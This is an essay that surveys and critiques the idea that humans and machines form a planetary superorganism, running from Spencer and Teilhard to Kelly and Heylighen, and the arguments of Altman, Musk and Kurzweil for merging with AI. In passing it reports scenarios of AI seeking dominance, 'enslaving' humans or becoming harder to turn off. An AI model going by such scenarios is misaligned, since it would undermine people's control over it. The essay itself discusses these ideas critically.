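# Merging Humans and AI into a Planetary Superorganism, and the Case Against Halting the Evolution of Intelligence

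## What the merger view claims and where it came from

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. Some transhumanists also believe that humanity and its machines are growing together into one planet-wide organism, and that it is sensible for people to join with artificial intelligence (AI) rather than compete with it. They think trying to halt this process is futile or harmful. Critics reply that nothing in evolution ensures that human values survive or that humans stay in charge, and that whoever results from such a union might not be us.

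A superorganism is a group of organisms so interdependent that the group behaves, or evolves, as one organism. The usual example is an ant colony. "Merger" means any lasting union of human minds with AI. In its mildest form, a person relies on AI every day for advice, memory and work. A brain-computer interface goes further by passing signals directly between a brain and a computer, so that a paralysed person can, for example, move a cursor by trying to move a hand. The most extreme form is uploading, which means copying or moving a person's mind into a computer, and nobody has done it yet. Much of the urgency in the debate comes from the prospect of superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The AI systems of late 2026 write most of the code at the leading laboratories, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more,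 and have helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

### Four separate claims

People who hold the merger view usually assert four things together:

1. A planetary superorganism of humans and machines is forming.
2. People should merge with AI.
3. Nobody can stop the growth of intelligence.
4. Trying to stop it does harm.

A person can accept some of these claims without accepting the others, partly because they are claims of different kinds. Whether a superorganism is forming is a factual question, and someone could believe that it is while dreading it. "People should merge" is advice, and someone might take it for private reasons, such as a failing body, without believing in the planetary organism.

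The claim that trying to halt the growth of intelligence is futile is in tension with the claim that halting it would be harmful. If nobody can stop that growth, nobody will suffer because it has stopped. Anyone who holds both claims has to attribute the harm to the attempt itself or to a delay in the benefits.

Even a complete proof of the superorganism claim would not show that we should join. Moynihan, in *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?*, describes how this problem came up in 1930, when Lionel Britton, a self-taught English socialist, staged a play in which humanity builds a mechanical brain in the Sahara. The brain outgrows the desert and does all the world's thinking, while people come to function like its neurons. Britton thought this would be splendid. Bertrand Russell, who admired him, pointed out that a brain rules its body as an autocrat, and asked whether we have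 any reason to think that hair and nails like being cut. Moynihan concludes that "Nature cannot teach us how we ought to act," which seems right.

### Three meanings of "evolution"

Much of the argument turns on the word "evolution", which different writers use for different processes.

In biology the central process is natural selection. Bourrat (2019) describes three conditions for it, which writers since Darwin have stated in various forms. The members of a population vary in some character (variation), the variation leads to differences in fitness, or roughly how many offspring each leaves (differential reproduction), and offspring inherit the character to some extent (heredity). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* uses the example of wolves whose long legs let them catch prey that would otherwise narrowly escape. Those wolves eat better and raise more pups,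 which tend to have long legs too. As Bourrat notes, the inheritance need not be perfect. If the wolves that breed have legs two centimetres longer than the population's average, and their pups inherit half of that difference, the next generation's average rises by one centimetre and the cycle starts again.

The process stops if any one condition is missing. If all the wolves have legs of the same length, selection has no differences to act on. Pups don't inherit their parents' advantage if leg length depends only on diet. None of the conditions involves intelligence or improvement, so selection will shrink a large brain where it uses more food than it helps the animal get.

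Other writers use "evolution" to mean cultural and technological change. People copy tools, words and laws from one another, alter them, and drop the ones that are no longer useful. This loosely meets all three conditions, but it differs from biological evolution. Ideas pass easily between strangers, an inventor can combine parts from many lineages, and machines do not reproduce, so someone has to build each one.

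People can also use deliberate design, deciding what they want and making it. The British physicist J. D. Bernal contrasted this with natural evolution in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). He wrote that evolution can only rework what already exists, as when part of a fish's gut becomes a swimming bladder and later a lung. Intelligence can start afresh, and he thought this more direct method "bound to supersede" the unconscious one.

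The difference between natural selection and design matters most when people say that nobody can stop evolution. Natural selection will continue as long as living things vary, inherit traits and reproduce unequally, whatever anyone decides. But training a larger AI model is mostly design, and a company can choose not to do it. Rivalry between companies and states may make it useless for any one of them to decline. That would be a serious argument for inevitability, but it would need evidence about how institutions compete, which the history of life on Earth does not provide.

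### From the social organism to the world brain

The comparison of a society with a living being goes back at least to Plato. In 1860, the English philosopher Herbert Spencer gave it a basis in biology. In *The Social Organism*, he argued that societies and organisms both start small, become more complex as they grow, develop parts that cannot live without one another, and outlast the units that make them up. He even observed that telegraph wires ran beside railways much as nerves run beside arteries.

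Spencer also listed four differences between a society and an organism. A society has no definite outline, its members live scattered over the land, and they move about. He thought these three differences were less sharp than they seemed, because some simple organisms are just as shapeless or scattered, and citizens who travel still mostly work in one fixed place. He was more troubled by the fourth, that in an animal one special tissue does the feeling, whereas in a society every member feels and the whole has "no corporate consciousness". He concluded that the state exists for its citizens and may not sacrifice them to some supposed good of its own.

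Later readers found it contradictory that Spencer, a champion of individual liberty, should compare people to body parts. Elwick (2003) traces this to Thomas Henry Huxley's rival version of the social organism, which had a directing centre and displaced Spencer's looser version in people's memories. Spencer's argument is still useful because it shows what a believer in a planetary mind would need to establish. If the whole did become conscious, one of his two premises would be false, but it would still be true that the members "do not and cannot" lose their own consciousness.

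Spencer's organism consisted of people, with their wires and railways as accessories. In 1863 Samuel Butler, then a young sheep farmer in New Zealand, argued that machines themselves evolve. His letter to The Press of Christchurch, *Darwin Among the Machines*, proposed that usefulness to humans does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. His example was the pocket watch, which descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He thought it was simply a question of time before machines kept us as we keep horses and dogs, and he expected them to treat us well because they would depend on us to repair them and build new ones.

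Butler then demanded the immediate destruction of every machine. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he argued, that only proved our servitude had already begun. The letter is satirical, and it is hard to say how much of it he meant. Still, it shows that two of the four claims are separate, since a writer can expect the machines to win without thinking it harmful to resist them.

Bernal contributed the idea of the merger itself, which he described as a series of surgical steps. An eminent physiologist breaks his neck, and doctors keep his brain alive on a supply of fresh blood. Surgeons then attach its nerves to instruments so that it can sense and act. Bernal reasoned that once a nerve can drive an electrical device, it can also reach a cell in someone else's brain, so several people can join in a "compound mind". Older members die and are replaced, but the compound mind keeps their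 memories. Eventually, synthetic parts replace the brain cells themselves. Bernal asserted without argument that this would not break the continuity of consciousness, although a great deal depends on it.

Bernal gave his scheme "about an even chance" of happening, and he doubted that everyone would take part. He thought perhaps a tenth of humanity, the scientists and technicians, would transform themselves, while the rest lived contentedly on an Earth managed as a "human zoo" so skilfully that they never noticed. Two things might prevent this split, in his view. Science has to recruit talent from the whole population, and scientists feel that they are ordinary members of the human race. He expected both to weaken with time.

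In lectures and articles of 1937, the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent World Encyclopaedia whose editors would keep in touch with every university and research institute and would sort, condense and correct what the world knew. Copies on microfilm could be sent anywhere, giving humanity a shared memory that no single disaster could destroy. Wells hoped the institution would guide public life without ruling it. He thought promoters would have to organise and fund it because it would not grow by itself, and he foresaw social collapse if they failed. Wells contributed the idea of a planetary memory to the tradition, but his plan did not require people to merge with machines or with one another.

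### The noosphere and the idea of inevitability

The belief that the growth of mind has a fixed direction came from the study of crabs. James Dwight Dana, an American geologist, catalogued Pacific crustaceans on an expedition that sailed in 1838 and noticed that the crab form, with its enlarged head, had appeared in several lineages. By Moynihan's account, he inflated this into a law of "cephalization", that all animal life tends toward bigger brains. Darwin called the theory "madness", but the Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky built on it. Vernadsky (1945) wrote in *The Biosphere and the Noösphere* that once a brain has reached a certain level, it never goes back and can only progress further.

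This is false as a law of biology, and superorganisms are counterexamples. Worker ants have smaller brains than their solitary ancestors did, as Moynihan reports, and human brains are also smaller today than our ancestors' were.

The more durable part of Vernadsky's essay is its claim that humanity had become "a large-scale geological force". His evidence was that people had produced metallic aluminium, which he said had never existed on the planet before, and billions of tons of metallic iron, which is rare in nature. He called this new state of the Earth, in which thought reshapes the living layer of the planet, the "noosphere", from the Greek for mind. The French philosopher Édouard Le Roy had introduced the word in 1927 after discussions with his friend Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Vernadsky used the word "evolution" only for living matter, not for machines.

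It is a little unclear how inevitable Vernadsky thought all this was. Moynihan quotes letters in which he called the noosphere's formation inevitable and unaffected by historical accidents, and concludes that he ruled out catastrophe. Vernadsky was more careful in the published essay, where he wrote that an immense future lies open if man "does not use his brain and his work for self-destruction". He also warned there that nobody can oppose the unity of mankind "with impunity", an early hint that resistance carries a penalty. But he was writing in 1943 about the war against Nazi Germany, and was not thinking of restraining technology.

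Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, came closest to holding the whole view. In *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947), he argued that the branches of the tree of life had always spread apart before humans appeared. Reflective thought reversed this, because creatures that know that they know can communicate and unite. He called the result a real "super-organism" and described its organs. Education serves as its heredity, storing more than any set of chromosomes could. Its machines form one network around the globe. Its brain is a "Brain of brains", made of people linked by radio, television and the first electronic computers. He conceded that no centre of superhuman consciousness had yet appeared, and allowed several million years for the process to finish.

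Teilhard de Chardin also made a version of the harm claim. In 1947, machines were putting tens of millions of people out of work, and he welcomed this as a release of energy for research. He called pushing the unemployed back into industry "a biological absurdity".

Teilhard de Chardin thought people would remain free inside such a being because union enlarges a person, as it does in a good team or between two lovers, provided that it comes from sympathy and not from mechanical pressure. He could therefore say that humanity moves "both freely and ineluctably" toward unity. One free will may lose its way, he argued, but a great many acting together will always find the road. This is the weakest step in the essay. A large group may well be better than one person at finding the way to a goal, but it does not follow that its members all want the same goal.

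His historical evidence was a trend from hunting bands through farming settlements and empires to the two great blocs of his own day, which he expected to merge somehow. One of those blocs broke up in 1991, and the world now has more than twice as many sovereign states as when he wrote. Trade and communication links have tightened much as he predicted, but a trend that is compatible with both political breakup and closer ties is weak evidence.

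The biologist Julian Huxley, whom Teilhard cited on the similarity between a brain and a thinking society, popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay about humanity's power to transcend itself. In the 1990s, philosophers such as Max More and Nick Bostrom helped turn the idea into an organised movement. Its members cared most about what people may do with their own bodies and minds, which makes them unexpected heirs to a theory that treats people as cells of a larger organism. Other writers, including Valentin Turchin, Gregory Stock and Francis Heylighen, developed the idea of a planetary organism from the 1970s onward, drawing on cybernetics and computer networks.

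## The view that humanity and its machines are becoming one planetary organism

Teilhard de Chardin described the planetary organism as having a brain and a heredity, but never convincingly explained what would assemble it. Later writers looked for an answer in cybernetics, the study of how systems with goals steer themselves through a changing environment. Some thought they had found a process that had already built animals and societies and was now organizing the whole planet.

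### Turchin's new level of control

Valentin Turchin, a Soviet physicist and computer scientist who emigrated to the United States, called this process the metasystem transition in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977). The emergence of the first many-celled organisms is an example.

The process begins with many similar systems living side by side. Before there were animals, each cell fed and divided independently. Some cells then stayed together, and a new level of control formed above them. Chemical signals, and later nerves, came to determine which cells divide and which become skin or muscle. Once this control exists, the controlled parts multiply and specialise. Turchin thought most of this growth comes after the new control forms, because extra cells are of little use until something can coordinate them. This is how a clump of near-identical cells can become a body with trillions of cells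 of many kinds. Since there are many such bodies, the process can start again one level up.

In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Metasystem Transition Theory*, Turchin and his collaborators explain how they reconstructed all of evolution since the Big Bang as a chain of these steps and then extended the chain into the future. In 1989 Turchin and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn applied the theory to humanity in *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, which lists four earlier transitions: molecules that copy themselves, many-celled organisms, intelligent organisms and human society. In human society, people use language as a body uses nerves, to carry messages and build a shared model of the world.

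Human intelligence, on their account, arose when an organism gained control over how its own mental images combine. That change happened inside one animal, without independent creatures joining together, so the list contains fewer precedents for a union of people than it has steps.

Turchin and Joslyn expected integration to continue in two directions. Cultures would grow in "width" into a world society with a world government. Some people would integrate in "depth" by connecting their nervous systems directly, forming "human super-beings" whose members would not have to die.

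They insisted that this integration "can only be free", and inferred that probably only a small part of humanity would join. They argued that life grows like a pyramid, with a base that widens as the top rises, and that most living matter is still microbes and other simple organisms. People who stayed out would live on as "human plankton". This resembles Bernal's split between the transformed few and the contented many. Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin (1993) repeated the prediction almost word for word.

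Turchin and Joslyn say that anyone may refuse integration, but the consequences they predict limit how free that choice would be. They say that the integrated part of humanity will control the universe, that the rest will be unable to compete with it, and that humanity will not survive if it adopts goals incompatible with integration. Their better argument for freedom is that individual creativity now drives evolution, as mutation once did, so a super-being that suppressed it, as totalitarian states do, would stagnate.

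They admit that integration and freedom are in tension, but reply that evolution has solved this problem before. Cells in a body still metabolise and divide, and the body lives through these functions. In the same way, they argue, a super-being would have to work through its members' free acts. But division is a poor example of freedom, because a healthy cell in an animal's body divides only when the signals around it permit, and one that divides regardless of them may become a tumour.

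### Metaman and its organs

In *Metaman* (1993), the American biophysicist Gregory Stock argued that humanity and its machines already form a single planetary organism. He counted it as the fourth great step in the organisation of life, after bacteria, complex cells and animals. According to Kirkus Reviews (1993), he described commerce and transport as its circulatory system and telecommunications as its nervous system, and suggested that space colonies might one day be its means of reproduction.

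The roboticist Hans Moravec reviewed Stock's book in *Mankind Unified, Transcended*. He wrote that Metaman's memory lies in human minds, libraries and electronic data banks, and suggested that the mass media might be its consciousness, because they can quickly turn the world's attention to a single issue. Stock identified its brain with the networks of science, government and business, which combine human thought and computer calculation.

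The organs overlap considerably. Moravec's version of the nervous system includes passengers and physical mail, so a railway is part of the circulatory system when it carries coal and part of the nervous system when it carries a letter. This overlap doesn't necessarily defeat the comparison, since blood also carries both food and hormones, but it shows how easily such a comparison can be made to fit any fact.

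Stock had a good argument for counting machines as part of the organism. He pointed out that shells and teeth are not alive, but they belong to an animal's body because its cells deposited them and they form part of its structure. The same holds for roads and computers. He concluded that humans and machines "are not competing; they are collaborating". He also denied that living inside Metaman diminishes anyone. It feeds and shelters people much as a body does its cells, and it gives an ordinary person in a rich country music, travel and fresh fruit that kings once lacked. But he thought that Metaman's need for data would override individual privacy, and that its long-term direction was largely beyond any individual's control.

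Publishers Weekly called Stock's book "supremely optimistic". Among other early reviewers, Kenneth Haygood complained that Stock gathered facts to support particular points without examining the forces that might interfere with his superorganism. Patric Hedlund cited the wars then breaking up Yugoslavia and doubted that Metaman's awareness would be enough to stop it from destroying itself.

Moravec's criticism is harder to answer because he agreed with nearly everything else in the book. He noted that relying on a single organism puts everything at risk if it fails. Stock had emphasised that Metaman could survive wars, droughts and plagues across a whole continent. Moravec worried about failures caused by the connections themselves, such as global depressions and speculative bubbles, in a system that nobody fully understands. The ability to survive the loss of a region does not protect against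 these. He said he would have more confidence once there were several Metamans, spread across the solar system or around nearby stars.

### Kelly's planetary machine

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed that all the world's connected computing devices together form a superorganism with behaviour of its own. He made the proposal in *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, and wanted it to be a claim that evidence could refute. He called the superorganism the One Machine. A device is part of it whenever it is communicating with the rest, so the boundary is clear. He estimated that the One Machine contained a quadrillion chips and used 5% of the planet's electricity.

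Kelly divided the hypothesis into four levels and made predictions for each. The first is that people have manufactured a superorganism, which will keep growing. The second is that it is autonomous, with some ability to repair, defend, maintain or improve itself, or to control its own goals. The third is that it is also smart. The fourth is that it is conscious, and Kelly expected a conscious machine to develop a working map of itself that distinguishes inside from outside. He suspected that the One Machine had passed the first two levels and was entering the third.

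For the third level, Kelly predicted that the machine would learn more languages, answer more questions, anticipate more of our actions, handle more of our money and become harder to turn off. Most of this has happened. But it would also have happened if companies had built better products and people had come to rely on them, so the successful predictions are only weak evidence for a superorganism rather than an industry. His evidence for the higher levels is even weaker. In a 2002 study of roughly 300 million packets of internet data, about 5% of the malformed packets could not be traced to hackers or software faults. Kelly suggested that such packets might be signals the network itself had created, though he acknowledged that undiscovered bugs could explain them.

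People were mostly users and teachers of the One Machine in that post. They became full members in *The Ninth Transition of Evolution*, where Kelly started from a list of eight major transitions in the history of life by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. The ninth would take us from human society to a global superorganism of humans and machines. He named four signs to expect:

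1. more cooperation among people, which benefits both them and the machine;
2. interdependence on a planetary scale;
3. more complex flows of information, with new ways of connecting and organising;
4. a new level of control, comparable to DNA, the spinal cord or government, which takes over some functions to the benefit of the parts.

The first three of Kelly's four signs are too easy to satisfy. The spread of the telegraph and the steamship would have met them in the nineteenth century. The fourth, which is Turchin's criterion again, is the one that could distinguish an organism from a busy market, but Kelly named nothing that yet plays this part for the planet. He also quotes Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's point that the smaller units often lose the ability to reproduce outside the larger one, but he leaves this much more demanding test out of his list.

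Kelly still holds the general idea. In a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2014), he said that people now live inside a superorganism they made and depend on it to survive. By his count, only a quarter of the energy we use goes to humans, and the rest goes to the machine.

### Heylighen's mechanism

The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen thought that earlier writers, including Stock, had mostly pointed out similarities between societies and organisms without explaining what produced them. *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) starts with a definition of life from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. They defined a living system as a network of processes that keeps producing its own components, the way a cell makes its own molecules. Heylighen argued that society does this too, because people use tools to raise more people and build more tools. He concluded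 that only global society is alive in this sense, since every country imports goods and knowledge and so no single country produces all its own components.

The definition does not mention reproduction. Heylighen defends this omission by noting that a childless aunt is still alive. That is fair, but she belongs to a species that reproduces. Maturana and Varela would have reserved the term for biological organisms.

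Heylighen concedes early on that human society probably resembles a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can also survive alone, more than it resembles an ant nest. He is less concerned with whether society is strictly a superorganism than with whether it is useful to model it as one. This position is sensible but much weaker than Stock's claim that the superorganism "is truly a living entity".

Heylighen sets out his mechanism most fully in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*. He argues that, whatever people compete over, those who get the same result with less time or material tend to win, and the others copy them or drop out. Over time this lowers what he calls friction, the loss of energy or information between cause and effect. By his estimate, a letter on horseback carried about 0.03 bits of information per second and a telegraph about 3, while the best fibre-optic cables carry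 billions.

Low friction lets the effects of an action travel further, just as a hard billiard ball passes on a blow that soft clay would absorb. Strangers on different continents therefore begin to affect one another, and at first they often get in one another's way. Heylighen regards conflict as another kind of friction that selection tends to reduce, because people who constantly obstruct each other achieve less than people who have found rules for staying out of each other's way.

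Those rules can arise without a plan. An animal crossing a field flattens the tall grass, and the next animal takes the easier route and flattens it further, until there is a path. In this process, which biologists call stigmergy, one creature leaves a trace in a shared medium that prompts another to act, though neither intends to cooperate or even knows the other exists. The more often ants find food along a trail, the more scent they leave on it, and the more ants follow. Heylighen compares this with learning in the brain, where successfully used connections grow stronger and others weaken. He and his student Johan Bollen designed rules to make web links behave the same way, though nobody had applied them to the whole web when he wrote.

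His example of Wikipedia brings these steps together. Copying a page online costs almost nothing, so millions of people can work on one encyclopedia. A reader notices a gap in an article and fills it. That change is a trace, which may prompt a later reader to correct the date or improve the wording. Typically a few dozen people edit an article this way, with no editor-in-chief assigning the work, and most of them never exchange a message. They tend to keep good passages and remove bad ones, and anyone can undo damage because the site keeps every old version. People also link to the pages they find useful. Google's PageRank method uses those links to rank pages, treating a page as important when important pages link to it. The ranking leads more readers to the article, and some of them improve it again.

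This is the tradition's best illustration of a global brain, but particular people and organizations still hold power over it. Wikipedia's administrators can lock pages and ban contributors, a foundation owns the servers, and Google decides how its ranking works. Use is also an imperfect guide to value. An ant strengthens a trail because it has found food, whereas a click may record only that a headline caught someone's eye. A network that strengthens whatever people click on will favor what attracts them, which may not be what helps them.

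Heylighen believed that the process feeds on itself, and supported this with a model of world population by the social scientist Andrey Korotayev and colleagues. Let N be the number of people, T the level of technology, and a, b and c constants:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

In the first equation, population grows toward bT, the number of people that current technology can support. In the second, technology grows faster when there is more of it to build on and when there are more people to invent things. If population stays near its ceiling, N is roughly bT, and the second equation becomes dT/dt = cbT². A quantity whose growth rate is proportional to its square doubles faster each time and reaches infinity at a finite date, whereas an exponential doubles at regular intervals.

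The model accounts for over 99% of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962, but fails after that because families became smaller. Heylighen suggests that the feedback has moved from numbers of people to "human potential", meaning their health, education and capacity to invent, and that the curve therefore still points to a transition around 2040. He puts little weight on the date, and should perhaps be as cautious about the curve, since he grants that human potential is hard to quantify, and a good fit for population up to 1962 is no evidence about human potential afterwards.

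### Symbiosis and the recent versions

In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas builds on the work of Lynn Margulis, who showed that complex cells arose when one kind of microbe came to live inside another. He argues that such mergers contribute more than small mutations do to making life more complex. Random variation can tune an existing design, but joining two working systems creates a new one with the abilities of both.

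He supports this with a computer experiment. He and his colleagues filled a simulated soup with short random strings of code. They repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and separated the halves. After many such encounters, programs that copied themselves often appeared and took over the soup. This happened even with random mutation switched off, so these programs must have arisen from the strings acting on one another.

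Agüera y Arcas argues that human societies and their tools are already symbiotic wholes, and that AI continues that history. His account suits humans and computers better than Turchin's in one respect, because it involves unlike partners joining and doesn't require many similar ones. But the experiment concerns how copying and complexity begin, so it doesn't show how a weaker partner would fare. The microbes that became mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, have survived for well over a billion years, but they lost most of their genes and can no longer live alone.

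In *Bacteria to AI*, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles also speaks of symbiosis. She proposes an "integrated cognitive framework" that covers bacteria, plants, animals, people and some AI systems, all of which she thinks make meaning in some way. In the essay *We Are Already Post-Human* (October 2026), Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of *Noema*, reports her view that humans were never the self-contained, rational individuals of Enlightenment philosophy. We would die without our gut bacteria. We now also depend on chips and networks to move food, fly aircraft and run markets, and decisions emerge from people and devices together, so in that sense we are already "post-human".

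Hardly anyone disputes that we depend on computers in this way, but that dependence does not make us one being with them. People also depend on wheat, and few would say that a farmer and a field are a single individual. Hayles mostly avoids this mistake by talking of assemblages, and she disagrees with transhumanists who hope to upload their minds. Gardels goes further and describes us as already partway to a full fusion of humans and machines. He quotes Kelly, who now says that "we are already in the Singularity", meaning a gradual fusion with no sudden threshold.

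The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wants AI with general, human-like abilities to join a global brain of people and computers and make it more intelligent, according to a summary of his work in *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology* (Schmalzried, 2025). He argues for open, decentralised networks so that no small group gains control of it. Nothing in Turchin's or Heylighen's theory ensures that anyone will follow this proposal.

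### What believers disagree about

These writers all describe growing interdependence, but they disagree about whether the whole is or could be conscious. Stock thought that Metaman already thinks and may one day evolve "a sort of planetary 'consciousness'". Kelly described a machine that was becoming smart without being conscious. Hayles, in an interview with Love & Philosophy, separates cognition from consciousness, so she can call a network cognitive without supposing that it feels anything.

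Heylighen comes closest to an argument. He relies on the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory that consciousness is a "global workspace" through which the brain's specialised parts share their results, and says that the web is such a workspace for humanity. But Baars's workspace holds only a little at a time and sends it to the whole brain at once, while the web holds billions of pages that most people never see. The mass media of 1993 were a better match. Even a perfect match would establish consciousness only if Baars's theory is true, so Spencer's observation that society has no feeling of its own remains unanswered.

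They disagree more about whether the organism is good for us. Heylighen expected it to bring more freedom and diversity, because he thought complex systems work best when their parts act on their own initiative, and he rejected the comparison with Hitler's and Stalin's states. Moravec welcomed Metaman but thought that humans in their present form would soon stop being competitive parts of it, and could hope at best for "a comfortable retirement" or a redesign. Kelly has compared technology as a whole to a child that will leave home, and he told Edge that he wants us to teach it good principles first.

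Others accept the idea of a planetary organism but fear it. Schmalzried describes the economist Nate Hagens's human superorganism as unconscious and consuming energy and materials without regard to the Earth's limits. The biologist Peter Corning also believes that a global superorganism is emerging, but warns in *Superorganism* (2023) that its survival is in jeopardy unless people create a more effective system of collective self-government. Heylighen partially answers such fears, and Stock's early critics, by arguing that conflict and waste are friction that creates pressure for better institutions. That pressure worked often enough when there were many societies and the survivors could learn from one that collapsed, but, as Moravec saw, if a single planetary society collapses there may be no survivors to learn from it.

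The oldest disagreement is over whether the organism has a centre. Turchin's theory requires a new level of control, and the manifesto predicts a world government. Viktoras Veitas and David Weinbaum want neither. In *A World of Views* (2014), they imagine people, machines and organisations with many different outlooks, who form temporary coalitions, as open-source programmers do, and remain free not to cooperate. They expect this arrangement to flourish once technology has ended scarcity, which is a large assumption.

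Heylighen tries to satisfy both sides by treating the medium as the controller. He says that once a network of paths exists, it directs the animals more than any one animal alters it. He expects the internet to guide and "eventually control" our interactions in the same way, with no one in command. But unlike paths in the grass, the internet's main services have owners. In 2008, Kelly wrote that humans did not really govern the One Machine, and noted in the same paragraph that Google dominated its user interface.

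## The view that people should join with AI rather than compete with it

Stock and Heylighen described a union that would form around people whether or not they sought it. From about 2016, a few leaders of technology companies gave people a reason to seek it, which was safety. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence is coming.
2. It will displace people who stay separate from it and weaker than it, or hold them at its mercy.
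3. A union would give people and AI the same interests.
4. So union is the safest course.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell defended part of the first premise in the IEEE Spectrum article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He asked what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. This suggests that superintelligence is possible, though not necessarily imminent. Recent progress has made it hard to dismiss as remote. The other two premises are more doubtful. Even if all three are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without ruling out alternatives such as not building a superintelligence, or building one that stays separate from people and does what they want.

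### Altman's "one team"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the argument in 2017. In *The Merge*, he wrote that superhuman AI is going to happen unless we destroy ourselves first, and that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He therefore wanted "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Otherwise, he guessed, humanity would be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. In a 2016 interview with *The New Yorker*, quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, he said more bluntly that without a merge, "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us".

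Altman's argument assumes that AI will want dominance, but he doesn't argue for this. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, pointed out another assumption, that the machines will want to bring us with them. If they do, we are already fairly safe, and if they don't, it is hard to see why they would join with us.

Altman now describes the relationship differently. On 1 May 2026 he posted that OpenAI wants to build tools "to augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them". Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, contrasts this with Altman's earlier hopes for a merge, but the post did not retract them. He was talking about jobs, as Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* makes clear.

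His later statements go further. In June, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that AI should help people pursue their goals and "not become untethered from them". By September, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he was "unapologetically on Team Humanity" and held that AI "must always serve people". AI was part of the team he described in 2017, but by 2026 it worked for a team made up of people. In terms of the choice he offered in 2016, this looks like enslaving the AI, although the word fits only if the AI has interests of its own.

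He has not given up on merging, though. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Brain technology that made people cleverer would therefore raise the limit on AI too. He now seems to see merging as one aid among several rather than as the best-case scenario.

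### Musk's reasons for Neuralink

Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, and tweeted in 2017 that its aspiration was "to avoid AI becoming other" (Shen, 2017). He explained what he meant to the blogger Tim Urban for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. People send information to computers very slowly, often with two thumbs on a phone. A much faster intelligence would find us too slow to talk to and would go off by itself, and Musk thought that the more separate it was, the more likely it would be to turn on us. A fast enough link would make the AI a third layer of the mind. It would work with the cortex, which does most of our reasoning, as the cortex works with the limbic system, the older structures involved in hunger and fear.

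Musk's version of the second premise is stronger than Altman's because it does not depend on AI wanting dominance. In a 2018 interview recorded in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he observed that once one primate species became much smarter than the rest, it pushed the others into small habitats. People did not have to hate gorillas to do this. Musk told Urban that without a merger we might end up like house cats, and added that this would be a good outcome.

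He also argued that "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" should make decisions together, so that governments and large corporations would not have a monopoly on machine intelligence. If everyone had these enhanced abilities, any one person could do less harm with them.

Musk was still giving this account of Neuralink in April 2026, when he testified that its goal is "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis", as Fortune (2026) reported. The company's website, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony*, makes the more modest offer of restoring autonomy to people with unmet medical needs. These aims are compatible. In a 2019 talk covered in Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019), Musk had already described curing important diseases as the first aim and securing humanity's future relative to AI as the ultimate one.

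### Kurzweil's dates and Merge Labs

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues less from fear. In an interview with Qualcomm (2012), he said that by 2045 change would be too fast to follow unless we enhance our intelligence with AI. He expected the non-biological part of us to become "a billion times greater" than the biological part. Kurzweil relies on the first premise and a mild form of the second, in which people who don't merge fall behind. He would want the merger even if AI posed no threat. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues similarly that people will struggle to keep a collective grasp on the world without a "fusion of man and machine".

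Kurzweil repeated the 2045 date in 2019, according to Mind Matters' *Tech pioneer Ray Kurzweil*, and kept it in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. In the book, he also predicts that by 2029 AI will reach human level and pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges cannot tell it from a person in conversation. He expects tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels to connect the cortex to computers in the cloud in the 2030s.

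The forecast for AI has held up well. Chatbots already pass for people in short text conversations, and given AI's recent record in software and mathematics, 2029 may prove too cautious. The forecast for the brain looks much less reliable, though its date has not yet arrived. Nobody has linked a human cortex to the cloud with tiny robots. Musk told Urban in 2017 that people with no disability would be able to use an interface in about eight to ten years. That period is nearly over, and Neuralink was still running clinical trials in April 2026. The technologist Ramez Naam had told Urban that people without disabilities might not start getting implants for 50 years, though he hoped he was wrong.

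Kurzweil's method may explain the difference. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, using 49 calculating machines. That speed doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. AI developers can use cheaper computing almost at once, but it does much less to speed up surgery or clinical trials. There is therefore little reason to expect implants to follow the same curve.

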